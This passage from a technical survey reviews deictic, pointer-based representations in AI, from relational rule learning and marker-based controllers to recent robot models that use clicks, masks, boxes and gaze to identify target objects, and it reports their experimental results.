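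The agent therefore never guesses between two candidates the way Sonja did with the amulets. This is cautious, but it limits what a rule can predict. Pasula and colleagues introduced deictic references partly because a block may rest on several others. Yet each reference must fit exactly one object, so a rule for a block with two supports must include some other difference between them, such as colour.

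The agent learns its rules from examples that record the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards. It starts with only the default rule and repeatedly makes whichever change to the rule set most improves a score. The score rises when the rules give a higher probability to what happened, and falls by half a point for each condition or effect in a rule.

Pasula and colleagues describe three attempts to put block B2 on block B1. In two of them, B1 already has a block on top, and B2 lands once on that block and once on the table. In the third, B1 is clear and B2 lands on it. The default rule alone scores −21. Adding a rule that can't refer to the block on top of B1 raises the score to −10.443 but leaves one of the landings unexplained. Adding the reference "Z is on X" to that rule makes it longer and stops it from covering the third attempt, but still raises the score slightly,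 to −10.102. A separate rule for clear blocks then raises the score to −4.602. The learner adds a reference only if the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity.

The agent can also define new relations to use in its descriptions. It derived "above" from "on", and then "the top block of X's stack". This last description is useful because the gripper comes down onto the stack and usually grabs the top block, even when the planner specified a lower one.

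In simulated worlds without noise, Pasula and colleagues compared three kinds of rule on four actions. Propositional rules could mention only named objects, relational rules could use names and variables, and deictic rules could use variables and references but no names. Deictic rules were the most accurate for three of the actions, where excluding names helped because objects in the same role behaved alike. In the fourth, a driver walks to another place but sometimes gets lost and ends up at a random location connected to the starting point. The deictic learner could only approximate this set of locations, and the other two learners eventually did better by naming them.

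A harder test used a physics simulator with blocks of different sizes and piles that could fall over. The reward was the average height of the blocks. Doing nothing earned 9.2, and a person controlling the gripper averaged 16.2. Plans based on the full set of learned rules came close to the person's score. Without deictic references, the agent learned only a few very noisy rules, and the planner didn't act at all. Two other versions kept deictic references but lacked either noise outcomes or relations such as height, and they earned about as much as doing nothing.

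The simulator also gave the agent a complete and correct state, an assumption Pasula and colleagues call "ultimately indefensible", so the results don't show how well the rules would work with facts taken from a camera. The results still show the benefit of dividing the work between the planner, which chooses the block to act on, and the descriptions, which pick out everything else. The goal concerns the height of all the blocks, so the agent can't achieve it by redirecting its attention.

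Ofir Marom and Benjamin Rosman (2018) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier object-oriented learners described a situation by facts about kinds of object, such as "a box is touching a wall". Such facts can be too vague in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a person pushes boxes around a warehouse. If one of two boxes is against a wall, the fact is true whichever box is being pushed, so it doesn't determine whether that box will move.

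Marom and Rosman describe an object's behaviour relative to a central object. In Sokoban, where a person pushes boxes, the central object is the box whose movement the agent wants to predict. The agent considers whether the person is on one side of this box and whether something blocks it on the other. It can apply the same description to each box in turn, so it doesn't have to learn which one to attend to. In Sokoban and in Taxi, a grid world in which a taxi carries passengers, Marom and Rosman transferred the agent's knowledge of how objects move from one task to others without further training. The agent still needs a goal and a way to plan for it.

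### A marker that searches for green

Chapman wired Blockhead's marker movements by hand. Bonet, Palacios and Geffner (2009) used a planner to derive a smaller controller of this kind in *Automatic Derivation of Memoryless Policies and Finite-State Controllers Using Classical Planners*. One of their tasks, inspired by Chapman's and Ballard's work, is to move a marker to a green block somewhere in a row of towers.

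The marker starts in the bottom left corner and moves one cell up, down, left or right. It detects whether its cell is empty, contains a green block or contains a block of another colour. It also detects whether the cell is at table level. The controller has two states, q₀ and q₁, and starts in q₀:

| Controller state | What is under the marker | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (searching) | Non-green block, at any level | Up | q₀ |
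| q₀ | Empty cell at table level | Right | q₀ |
| q₀ | Empty cell above table level | Down | q₁ |
| q₁ (returning) | Non-green block above table level | Down | q₁ |
| q₁ | Non-green block at table level | Right | q₀ |

No rule covers a green block, so the marker stops when it reaches one.

Suppose the first column has three red blocks, the second is empty, and the third has a green block on top of a red one. The marker moves up three times and reaches an empty cell. It moves back down three times to the bottom block, then right once. The second column is empty, so it moves right again. In the third column it moves up once to the green block and stops, after nine moves.

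The controller works for any number of blocks because none of its rules depends on a count or a name. The marker's position records how far the search has got, and the two states record only whether the marker is searching or returning. The marker checks every cell of a tower before moving to the next. A tower of h blocks without a green one takes h moves up, h down and one right, so the marker reaches a green block, if there is one, after a finite number of moves. If there is none, the controller has no rule for ending the search.

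The controller needs two states because of perceptual aliasing. When the marker is on a red block in the middle of a tower, it should go up if it hasn't yet reached the top and down if it has. The view is the same in both cases, so no memoryless controller can choose correctly in both, but one bit of memory is enough to tell them apart.

To find the controller, Bonet and colleagues turned every possible rule into an action for the planner, such as "if the marker is on a red block and the controller is in q₀, move up and stay in q₀". Six observations, two states, four moves and two possible next states give 6 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 actions. The planner looks for a sequence of these actions that reaches the goal without using two different rules for the same observation and state. If the starting situation is uncertain, the same sequence must work from every possible start. The rules in the finished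 plan make up the controller.

The planner derived the controller in about 21 minutes from a single problem with eight blocks and five columns. Bonet and colleagues' first controllers solved particular arrangements of blocks but not arbitrary ones. They got the general controller only after banning sideways moves above table level, and they chose the number of states by hand. In another task, searching a grid for a prize, one of their controllers worked on taller grids than the one the planner had used, but not on wider ones.

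The goal in this task is for the marker to be on a green block, so redirecting attention is the right way to succeed. A robot would need another controller to act on the marked block. The colour is also built into what the marker detects, so someone who wanted a blue block would have to change the sensor.

### Registers and indexical features

Bonet, Drexler and Geffner (2024), in *On Policy Reuse*, made markers part of a more general language for policies. Each rule has a condition on features of the state and specifies how those features should change. For example, if a block is in the way, the number of blocks in the way should go down. A register is a memory slot that holds an object. An indexical feature, such as the number of blocks above the block in register 0, depends on both the state and the contents of a register.

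The instruction Load(C, r) puts an arbitrary member of the set C into register r, and Bonet and colleagues compare this to placing a marker. Whoever writes the policy must therefore make sure that every member of C is suitable. For example, the set of all red blocks is too broad if the red blocks aren't interchangeable.

Bonet and colleagues give two policies for putting block x on block y, wherever the two are. The version without registers has only four rules, but it needs a feature that counts all the blocks above x or y. The version with registers has 14 rules and nine memory states, and it doesn't count anything. Suppose x is at the bottom of a tower with b₁, b₂ and b₃ on top of it, and y is clear:

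1. The policy loads x into register 0 because x has something on top of it.
2. It loads b₁, the block directly above x, into register 1.
3. It moves register 1 up to b₂ and then to b₃, which has nothing above it.
4. It picks up b₃ and puts it somewhere that isn't above x or y.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until x is clear, then picks up x and places it on y.

At each point, the policy has to find only the block directly above another. Blockhead used a marker in much the same way to find the top of a pile.

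This policy receives x and y as named objects from a planning goal and has access to the full state. Registers let the designer turn it into a module that other policies can call with different blocks. A tower-building module loads the lowest misplaced block into its own register, calls the first module to put that block where it belongs, and then calls itself for the next block up. A third module uses the tower-building module to reach any arrangement of blocks.

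When one module calls another, the system saves the caller's registers and restores them afterwards, so the called module can move its markers without affecting the caller's. Pengi needed new gates for each new goal, but in this system a person can state a goal with ordinary names, such as on(BLOCK-37, BLOCK-4). The modules then break the goal into steps that work for whatever blocks are in the registers.

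Bonet and colleagues prove that the system finds a plan in polynomial time if the policy can't loop or get stuck and each step it leaves to the planner is simple enough. They remark that the computational value of deictic representations "has not been clear", and cite the MIT experiments. They argue that registers allow policies to be reused and make the features simpler. They support this with worked examples, but they leave learning for later and so don't measure whether registers make policies easier to learn.

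*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) points out a danger specific to registers. Loading a different object into a register can change the value of a feature even though nothing in the world has changed, so a badly written policy could keep switching between two blocks without touching either.

The paper checks for endless loops using a graph with one node for each combination of memory state and rough feature values, ignoring which objects are in the registers. With 100 objects, two registers have 10,000 possible contents, so ignoring them keeps the graph from growing with the number of objects. A policy that passes the check cannot loop forever on any task. The paper leaves modules that call one another for future work.

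### When two situations can count as one

Rules written by a designer assign objects to Bonet's registers. A learner that reuses a skill has to find the right objects itself and know when two situations are similar enough for the same skill to work. Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto defined this similarity with the MDP homomorphism, a mapping from a Markov decision process to a simpler one that preserves everything needed to act optimally.

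The mapping uses a function f to turn each state s into a simpler state f(s). For each state s, it also uses a function gₛ to turn each action a into a simpler action gₛ(a). The action function depends on the state because the same simple action can require different movements in different states. For instance, "kick the cube next to me" means kicking left in one position and right in another.

If R and T are the rewards and transition probabilities of the original process, and R′ and T′ those of the simpler one, two conditions must hold for every state and action:

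R′(f(s), gₛ(a)) = R(s, a)

T′(f(s), gₛ(a), s′) = Σ T(s, a, s̄), summed over all states s̄ with f(s̄) = s′

The first condition requires matching actions to earn the same expected reward. The second requires them to lead to each simpler state with the same total probability. Every action in the simpler process must also correspond to a real action in each state it covers. The optimal values then agree:

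Q\*(s, a) = Q′\*(f(s), gₛ(a))

A learner can therefore find the best policy for the simpler process and use it in the original. Two Pengo boards that differ only in whether a bee is called BEE-34 or BEE-35 meet these conditions. The two identical-looking cells in the corridor example don't, because stepping forward earns 100 in one and nothing in the other. A homomorphism thus gives an exact test for harmless aliasing, in which merged situations have the same values and best actions.

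Ravindran had used this theory to define skills "without an absolute frame of reference", as he wrote in an abstract for *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*, a University of Massachusetts seminar. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a skill an option, meaning a policy for part of a task with a condition for when to stop. The designer or learner defines the skill once in terms of roles, and the agent must bind those roles to objects each time it uses the skill.

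In *Deictic Option Schemas*, Ravindran, Barto and Mathew (2007) let the agent represent a task with pointers. A Bayesian algorithm learns the right representation for each part of the task, and they tested the algorithm in a complex game.

Bayesian reasoning can be used to choose which object a pointer refers to, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent has a skill for escaping from "the monster chasing me", and two monsters, A and B, look the same. A chasing monster moves towards the agent on 80% of steps, and a wandering one does so on 40%. If the agent initially considers A and B equally likely to be the pursuer and then sees A approach, the odds that A is the pursuer become 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. After five such steps, the odds are 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

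This evidence arrives at every step, so the agent can place its pointer before the task is over. But the agent may rely on old evidence for too long. If B now takes over the chase and A wanders off, each step on which A fails to approach changes the odds by only a factor of three (0.2 against 0.6), so it takes four such steps to outweigh the earlier five. For a role-following skill, the agent should give recent evidence more weight.

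### Judging a movement by a picture of its target

The systems described so far choose from a list of objects. *Deictic Image Mapping* (Platt, Kohler and Gualtieri, 2018) works directly from images and refers to places instead of objects. At each step, the robot chooses a position and orientation for its hand, then opens or closes its gripper there. Separate motion-planning software finds a path that avoids collisions.

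For each candidate movement, the system crops a square patch from the camera image, centred on the hand's target position and rotated to match the hand's orientation. A neural network estimates the movement's value from this patch, the proposed gripper action, the gripper's current state and a short history of earlier patches and actions. The robot then carries out the movement with the highest estimated value.

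Each patch shows "the place where my hand would be". The system compares all these places before the robot moves, so the robot, unlike the MIT agents, doesn't have to learn a sequence of looks or remember where its attention was.

Platt and colleagues first tried a small task in which the robot picks up one of two disks on a grid and puts it next to the other. Each patch covers 3 × 3 cells. If the robot is about to put a disk to the left of another, the patch has an empty centre with a disk on the right, wherever on the grid this happens, so what the network learns in one place applies everywhere on the grid. A standard deep Q-network, which chose among grid positions, needed more training as the grid grew from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells. On the largest grid, the network with patches learned considerably faster.

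Platt and colleagues prove that their mapping is an MDP homomorphism under two conditions:

- The scene affects the gripper's next state only through what is visible in the patch. If the robot tries to grasp a plank whose far end is pinned under a heavy box, the patch may not show why it fails.
- The reward depends only on information in the simplified states and actions. A reward for putting a block in the left half of the table breaks this condition if the patches don't show which half they come from.

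These two conditions don't ensure that similar situations offer the same choices. Suppose one table has two disks far apart and another has a single disk. The patch around a disk is the same on both tables. Picking up a disk is worth γ on the first table, because the robot can place it next to the other disk one step later for a reward of 1, but it is worth nothing on the second. A network that receives only the patch and the gripper's state can't give the right value for both. Most of the experiments began each episode with a fixed number of objects, which makes this problem less likely.

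In a larger simulated task, the robot had to pick up one block and line it up with another. It had 26,912 possible actions, made up of 29 × 29 positions, 16 orientations and two gripper actions. Platt and colleagues trained it on eight tasks of increasing difficulty, starting with one that had only 100 possible actions. The training took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. The robot did well on all eight tasks, but the standard network was earning almost no reward by the fourth, and they stopped training it there.

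The patches may not account for the whole difference, because the system that used them also had a better method of selecting past experience to learn from. The gradual training also mattered, since the network with patches could learn the fourth task but not the fifth when it started from scratch.

Scoring so many patches took more memory than the computer had on the last two tasks, so the system first used a rough estimate to choose promising positions and then compared orientations only at those. On the earlier tasks, this shortcut lowered the average reward by about 15%.

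Platt and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm with a two-finger gripper and a depth camera:

| Task | Success rate | Average steps | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put three cubes in a row | 94% | 7.8 | 50 |
| Stack three cubes | 90% | 4.7 | 50 |
| Stack four cubes | 84% | 6.9 | 50 |
| Stack one long block on another | 80% | Not given | 83 |
| Put a cube in a mug | 94% | 2.7 | 50 |

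Each move needs a pick and a place, so stacking three cubes takes at least four steps and stacking four takes at least six. The robot therefore wasted few actions on these tasks. The mugs in the last task were different from those in training. Platt and colleagues didn't run another learning method on the real robot, so the table shows that the approach works on physical objects but not how much the patches contributed.

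They acknowledge that the robot responds poorly to anything relevant outside the patch. They suggest a patch that covers the surroundings at several resolutions, as the human eye does, but had not tried it.

Two identical cubes with similar surroundings also produce the same patch, so the network gives them the same value. This helps when any cube will do, as in all the stacking tasks. If a person wants one particular cube, the robot's input must include something extra to mark it.

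## Pointing out goals to vision-language-action models, 2025–2026

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction, normally a sentence, into robot movements. In 2025 and 2026, several groups found ways to mark the intended object in a VLA's input, so that a user can click on the object, draw a box round it, point at it or look at it, and say only "pick up this block".

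### What goes wrong with descriptions

According to *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), Bangerter found in 2004 that speakers prefer short phrases when they can point and use longer descriptions when they can't. Descriptions get especially long when several objects look alike. In *Point What You Mean*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with eight identical bottles on a desk and with eggs in a four-by-four tray, where an instruction might ask for the egg in row 2, column 3.

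The words usually contained enough information to identify the target. General vision-language models, which only had to locate it in the image, found about 70% of the bottles and 60% of the eggs. A VLA that Yu and colleagues trained on many such phrases picked up the right bottle in 43.3% of trials and the right egg in 10%. Poor grasping explains little of the gap, because a version of the same VLA that received a box drawn around the target succeeded in 94.3% of bottle trials and 86.7% of egg trials.

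Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, looked for the cause in six VLAs. In LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, they recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the models almost always closed the gripper at the requested object's original position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

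In a second test, they kept the scene unchanged but requested a different object. Three models still went to the place they had learned for that scene's original task. The other three, π0.5 and two related models, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been during training, so for these models an object's name worked much like the name of a location.

Yet π0.5 can still find the object. The part of the network that processes the object's name gives extra weight to the image region where the object now is. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes from the instruction to the arm, one in which the words first combine with the image and one in which they affect the movement directly. Blocking the route through the image reduced reaches for the moved object from 29 in 200 (excluding 13 that might have been habit) to none, while blocking the direct route raised them to 64. In the original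 scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the second while the model was running, without retraining it. On tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Better use of words may reduce the need for pointing, but most attempts still failed.

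### From a click to a mask

Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *DeicticVLA*, built a single policy that accepts words, clicks or both. An instruction with a click goes through these steps:

1. The user taps an object in the overhead camera image, which a tablet displays.
2. SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, works out which pixels belong to the object at that point. This set of pixels is the deictic mask.
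3. SAM 2 tracks the object and updates the mask about 30 times a second.
4. The system passes the mask to π0, a pretrained VLA, along with the camera images, the robot's current state and a text instruction.
5. π0 outputs a short sequence of movements.

If the user gives only clicks, the text is always "follow visual instruction". If the user gives only words, the mask is empty.

A mask can have one of three roles. A target mask marks the object to move, and a goal mask marks where to put it. A reference mask marks a landmark, such as the bottle that "this" stands for in "put the tea next to this on the tray". The robot should leave that bottle in place and take the one beside it.

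Yanagida and colleagues compared four ways of giving the masks to π0. Two alter the camera image, either by drawing a red box round each marked object or by fading everything except the marked objects and the robot. The other two leave the image unchanged and supply the masks separately. π0 cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. These two methods do the same with the mask, producing zeros if it is empty, and add its numbers to those of the image either before the visual network processes the image ("early") or afterwards ("late").

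The early and late methods first merge all the masks into a single channel. For each pixel p,

M(p) = max(M₁(p), M₂(p), …)

so p has the value 1 if it belongs to any marked object. The merged mask shows which objects matter but not which role each one has. When the user marks a toy and a basket, the policy can infer that the toy goes in the basket. When the user marks two identical bowls, "put this one in that one" produces the same mask as the reverse, because the maximum doesn't depend on the order of the clicks. Pengi's visual operators avoided this problem by referring to each marker by number. The red boxes have no role labels either, so the policy has to work out the roles from the words, the kinds of object and what it learned in training.

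### Eight identical bowls

Yanagida and colleagues first compared the methods in LIBERO, using perfect masks from the simulator so that segmentation errors couldn't affect the results. On familiar layouts, all four methods averaged between 94.1% and 95.6% success across the three kinds of instruction.

These scores are weak evidence that the policy uses the masks. To measure how much it relies on them, the researchers switched the masks off, kept the text the same, and recorded how far the success rate fell. With clicks alone and the late method, it fell 33.4 points from 95.3%, so the policy still completed about 62% of tasks when nothing was marked and its only instruction was "follow visual instruction". It could often guess the task from a familiar scene, as three of Zhang's models did.

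The researchers then used new layouts that didn't give the task away. In one set, they rearranged the familiar objects. In the other, they filled every position where a black bowl had appeared in training, so the robot faced eight identical bowls. The table shows how many percentage points the masks added to the success rate:

| Method | Rearranged objects, words and click | Rearranged objects, clicks only | Eight bowls, words and click | Eight bowls, clicks only |
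|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 29.2 | 27.8 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Faded background | 26.2 | 24.8 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Separate mask, early | 9.1 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Separate mask, late | 29.2 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

With eight bowls, every method except the red box gained less than six points. The policies often took the wrong bowl even though the masks were correct. In the clicks-only condition, the mask was on the target bowl. Without a mask, the policy could only have guessed which bowl the user meant. Even with red boxes, which added 11.1 points, it was probably wrong more often than right.

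The policy may therefore fail to act on a click even when the click is linked to the correct object. Training affected whether the policy acted on that link. The policies in the table first learned the tasks from words alone for 30,000 steps, then from all three kinds of instruction for another 30,000. When the researchers mixed all three from the start for 60,000 steps, red boxes added only about one point on rearranged objects. When they left language-only examples out of the second stage, success with language alone on familiar tasks fell from over 90% to between 64% and 72%.

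### Blocks, bowls and stuffed toys

For the physical robot, an arm with a two-finger gripper, Yanagida and colleagues chose the late method, partly because it leaves the camera image unchanged. They trained one policy on 360 demonstrations of three tasks: picking up one of six coloured blocks, putting a block into one of two to five identical white bowls, and putting a stuffed toy into a basket. For comparison, they trained a second, language-only policy on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps.

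In the block and bowl tasks, "new combinations" meant, for example, counting from the right when the training instructions had counted from the left. "New concepts" included colours and ordinal numbers that hadn't appeared in the training instructions. These are the success rates:

| Task and condition | Trials | Language-only policy | Joint policy, language | Joint policy, words and click | Joint policy, clicks only |
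|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block, familiar instructions | 24 | 70.8% | 29.2% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| Pick a block, new combinations | 16 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Pick a block, new concepts | 16 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| Fill a bowl, familiar instructions | 15 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Fill a bowl, new combinations | 15 | 6.7% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Fill a bowl, new concepts | 20 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
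| Sort toys, familiar toys | 40 | 67.5% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Sort toys, new tablecloth | 40 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Sort toys, new toys of familiar categories | 24 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Sort toys, new categories | 12 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |

With toys from new categories, such as a crocodile or an onion, the joint policy succeeded in all 12 trials with each kind of pointing but in only 2 of 12 with language. The difference is too large to be luck, but the true success rate with pointing may be below 100%. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would complete all 12 trials in about 28% of such tests.

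On familiar instructions, the language-only policy did better on both block tasks than the joint policy did with pointing. It picked the right block in 17 of 24 trials, while the joint policy did so in 12 with words and a click and 11 with clicks alone. These gaps could easily be chance, and in the bowl task the language-only policy beat words and a click by a single trial. The gap was clearer when the joint policy received only words and picked the right block in 7 of 24 trials. Learning to use clicks therefore seems to have weakened its ability to follow familiar sentences. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that the second stage of training may have contained too few language-only examples.

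Pointing at blocks worked better in the conditions expected to be harder. With clicks alone, success was 45.8% for familiar targets and 93.8% for new concepts. The text was "follow visual instruction" in both cases, so the difference must come from the blocks and scenes. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that in familiar cases the policy had learned to associate particular scenes with particular movements, and that these habits competed with the mask. Zhang's experiments showed a similar conflict between habit and the current image.

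The robot's second camera, on its wrist, caused another problem. When the robot picked the wrong block, it tended to pick one that looked large in the wrist camera's image, while the blocks and their masks were small in the overhead image. Removing the wrist camera wasn't a solution, because the arm reached inaccurately without it in preliminary trials.

### After the click

When the user taps the screen, their attention and gesture determine the referent, as in "the block I'm tapping". SAM 2 then follows that block even if the user looks away or taps nothing else, so the goal is object-fixed. The mask works like a marker that Pengi's designers could have reserved for a dangerous bee.

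The user places the mask and a separate program moves it, so the robot doesn't have to learn where to put it. The robot also can't succeed by shifting its attention to an easier object, because π0 copies demonstrations and receives no reward for making a condition true.

The method depends on the tracker, which can fail if the arm covers the block as it reaches or if another block looks the same. Yanagida and colleagues didn't measure how tracking errors affected their robot, so it isn't known how many of its failures began with a lost or misplaced mask. If SAM 2 lost the block and returned an empty mask, a policy working from clicks alone would receive the same input as in the simulation test with masks switched off. It would probably carry on with whatever task the scene suggested instead of stopping. If the mask moved to a look-alike, nothing in the policy's input would indicate the error.

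In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) also track masks with SAM 2. They report that searching for the object afresh in every frame makes the mask switch between similar objects, whereas tracking can keep the mask on the right object even when it is completely invisible for several seconds. This suggests that tracking could handle a brief obstruction by the arm, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone swapped two identical cups behind the arm.

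In Yu and colleagues' Point-VLA, the user draws a box on the first overhead image. The policy receives this marked image unchanged throughout the task, alongside the current camera images, and must match the box to the current scene without a tracker. It averaged 92.5% success over six tasks, compared with 32.4% for the text-only version.

Yu and colleagues also moved the egg tray by up to 10 cm after the user had drawn the box. Point-VLA still picked the right egg in 80% of trials. When it was given the same box as numbers in the text, the policy succeeded in only 37%, because it had learned to go to particular positions in the image. The drawn box worked better partly because they randomly shifted the marked images during training, so the policy had to locate the target relative to its surroundings. Without this step, success with the moved tray fell to 20%.

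Point-VLA can therefore follow an egg that moves with its tray, but if someone swapped two identical eggs between slots, it would probably take the new egg in the marked slot, because that egg would match the first image. Its goal is closer to "the egg in this slot" than to a particular egg, which makes it role-following. DeicticVLA's tracker would instead try to follow the original egg to its new slot. Yu and colleagues list moving targets, large viewpoint changes and heavy occlusion among the limits of marking only the first frame.

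### How much a click covers

A click also doesn't specify the extent of what the user is pointing at. Someone who clicks on a mug's handle may want the robot to move the mug or to grip it by the handle. A click on a toy in a basket could refer to the toy or to the basket with everything in it. DeicticVLA's segmentation step returns one mask per click, which fixes the extent before the policy receives any input. The experiments used separate blocks, bowls, toys and baskets, for which the extent is usually easy to choose.

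A box sets the extent more directly, since the user chooses its size. It can also mark an empty place. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put a cup on a bare tabletop with nothing nearby to refer to. It succeeded in 95% of trials with a box and 30% with a description such as "15cm to the right and 10cm forward". A click on the tabletop would be harder to interpret, because the object at that point is the whole table.

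According to Yu and colleagues, the box specifies what to grasp, while the policy learns how to grasp it from demonstrations. A user who drew a box around a mug couldn't use the box to ask for a different grip.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze2Act*, dealt with parts by using two marks at once. Their user wears glasses that track gaze, and says a keyword while looking at an object. The system then works as follows:

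1. It segments the object at the gaze point in the image from the glasses.
2. It segments every object in the robot's own camera image and picks the one whose visual features are most similar.
3. Within that object, it finds the point that best matches the spot the user was looking at.
4. It outlines the object in the robot's image and, if the task concerns a part, adds a bright patch around the point. It also passes this information directly to the part of the VLA that produces movements.
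5. It tracks the object until the user says the keyword again.

In ten tasks that required choosing a whole object, with 50 trials each, a humanoid robot whose VLA was guided by gaze succeeded in 89.0% of trials on average. The same VLA with only a detailed description succeeded in 24.2%, and the better of two systems that derived masks from the description succeeded in 46.4%. In five tasks that involved parts of objects, the robot guided by gaze succeeded in 72.4% of trials. The hardest of these were grasping a hammer by its handle (62%), head (64%) or neck (68%).

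The system doesn't determine from gaze whether the user means a whole object or part of it. Zuo and colleagues decided for each kind of task whether to add the bright patch. They left it out when the robot only had to choose an object, because the patch might have drawn the gripper to whatever spot the user happened to look at. In an ordinary kitchen, the user's words would have to make this distinction, as in "pick this up" and "hold it here".

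The second step also brings back some of the ambiguity that gaze is supposed to remove. If the user looks at one of two identical cups, the system finds that cup in the robot's image by its appearance, so only differences in the surroundings could tell the two apart. In the tests, the researchers could still describe the objects unambiguously to the language-based systems, for example as a red patterned cup with a white lid, so these objects were not true duplicates.

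A user may also have no particular object in mind. Yanagida and colleagues point out that deictic masks can't naturally express "all the red blocks" or "any vegetable", and that words work better for these. A user could click on every red block, but this would leave out any red block added later.

### Gestures and moving marks

Hand gestures need another step because a finger indicates a direction rather than a pixel. *GIVE* (2026) describes a system that estimates the positions of a person's finger joints, draws them on the robot's camera image, and extends a line from the index finger into the workspace. Its designers found that the drawn hand alone didn't show which object the person meant. The line helps, but it can still pass over two objects, as in Pook's door-opening system. In Yu and colleagues' system, a multimodal model can instead use an image of the pointing hand to draw a box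 around the object it identifies as the target. If the interface shows the box, the user can correct it before the robot moves.

People also change their minds after a robot has started to move. Zuo and colleagues tested this by having the user choose a new target partway through a task without changing the words. The robot switched and completed the task in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two systems with language-derived masks. Sonja's adviser could redirect the program with "No, the other one!", but Chapman had built Sonja to respond to such corrections. A VLA trained on complete demonstrations may have had few examples of a target changing partway through, and Zuo and colleagues found that updating the mask often didn't redirect the arm.

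Another drawback of pointing by gaze is that people look at things they don't want the robot to touch, for instance while searching or checking for obstacles. The system reduces this problem by using gaze only at the moment of the keyword, but Zuo and colleagues still list drifting and exploratory gaze as a limitation.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, recorded where people looked while controlling a two-armed robot through a headset, and trained a small network to predict this point from recent images and the instruction. When the robot works alone, the network draws a crosshair at the predicted point in every frame. The crosshair moves to where the network predicts a person would look next, so it is closer to Ballard's account of gaze than to a click. Over six tasks with 50 trials each, it raised average success from 26.3% to 56.0%.

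In one task, the robot had to catch a rolling ball. It succeeded in 14% of trials without a crosshair and 12% with a crosshair on the ball's current position. Success rose to 38% with a crosshair where a simple calculation predicted the ball would be about half a second later, and to 52% with predicted human gaze. With 50 trials each, the difference between 38% and 52% could be due to chance. Marking the right object was not enough because the robot needed to know where the ball would be.

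The user doesn't gesture while the robot is working, so the crosshair can't add information about which of two identical objects the user wants. It can only help the robot use the instruction it has. Zhou and colleagues tested this by switching the instruction between stacking red bowls and stacking yellow bowls in the same scene. With the crosshair, the robot's success rate rose from 40% to 84% for red bowls and from 36% to 60% for yellow ones.

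*Pointing-VLA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also has a model produce the marks. This model outputs points, maps of where to grasp, and paths, which guide a separate VLA. On a physical robot, this guidance raised the success rate from 52.7% to 80.7%. As with the crosshair, the model still has to work out from the instruction what the user is referring to, so the method does not resolve ambiguous instructions.

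### My cup

Some goals require the robot to bring one particular object, even on another day or in another room. Lee and colleagues studied instructions such as "bring my cup", where several cups are on the table and only one belongs to the user. A click would identify the cup for one task, but the user would have to click again the next time. "My cup", like the name BLOCK-37, is meant to refer to the same object each time.

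In this system, the user supplies about five photographs of the object in advance. When an instruction mentions "my cup", a detector finds all the cups in the camera image. The system matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles and selects the cup with the most matches. SAM 2 creates a mask of that cup and tracks it. The system then tints the masked cup, for example red, and changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup". The VLA needs no further training and receives a kind of instruction it can already follow.

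The system uses the photographs once, at the start of the task, to identify the cup, and a tracked mark then keeps track of which cup it is. The search takes 0.26 seconds, and each tracking update takes 0.02 seconds. The VLA does not need to learn whose cup it is, so the same skill works for anyone's cup.

Lee and colleagues tested a robot arm on eight kinds of object, with one target and two look-alikes each and 20 trials per task. When the robot only had to select the object, it chose correctly in 80.0% of trials, compared with 30.0% for the unaided VLA. When it also had to move the object, it succeeded in 58.8% of trials, compared with 18.8%. In a simulated task with a pen holder, written descriptions of the object's appearance helped much less than a tinted mask. The unaided VLA succeeded in 8.5% of episodes, compared with 8.9% with a short description, 9.1% with a long one and 60.3%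 with the mask.

They also taught the system a new word for each object. A vision-language model learned to recognise the objects from these words with over 95% accuracy, but transferring the words to the VLA improved success far less than the mask did. As the robot moved, the word's influence often drifted to other objects in the image. The VLA could also act on the wrong object even when the word still picked out the right one, which resembles what Zhang and colleagues found with moved objects.

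Success also depended on the form of the mark. In simulated tasks on another robot, tinting the whole object gave 83.5% success, while points, arrows and numbered markers gave between 28% and 36%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difference between showing where to act and showing which object to act on. Familiarity may also explain the gap, since the VLA hadn't been trained on any of these marks and phrases like "the red cup" are more familiar than references to a numbered dot. DeicticVLA's policy, which had learned to use its masks, did best when red boxes marked the target among identical bowls.

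Photographs can identify a particular object only by its appearance. If two colleagues own the same model of mug, the votes can't show whose is whose, and the system will choose one anyway. A click would work, as long as the person clicking knows which mug is theirs.

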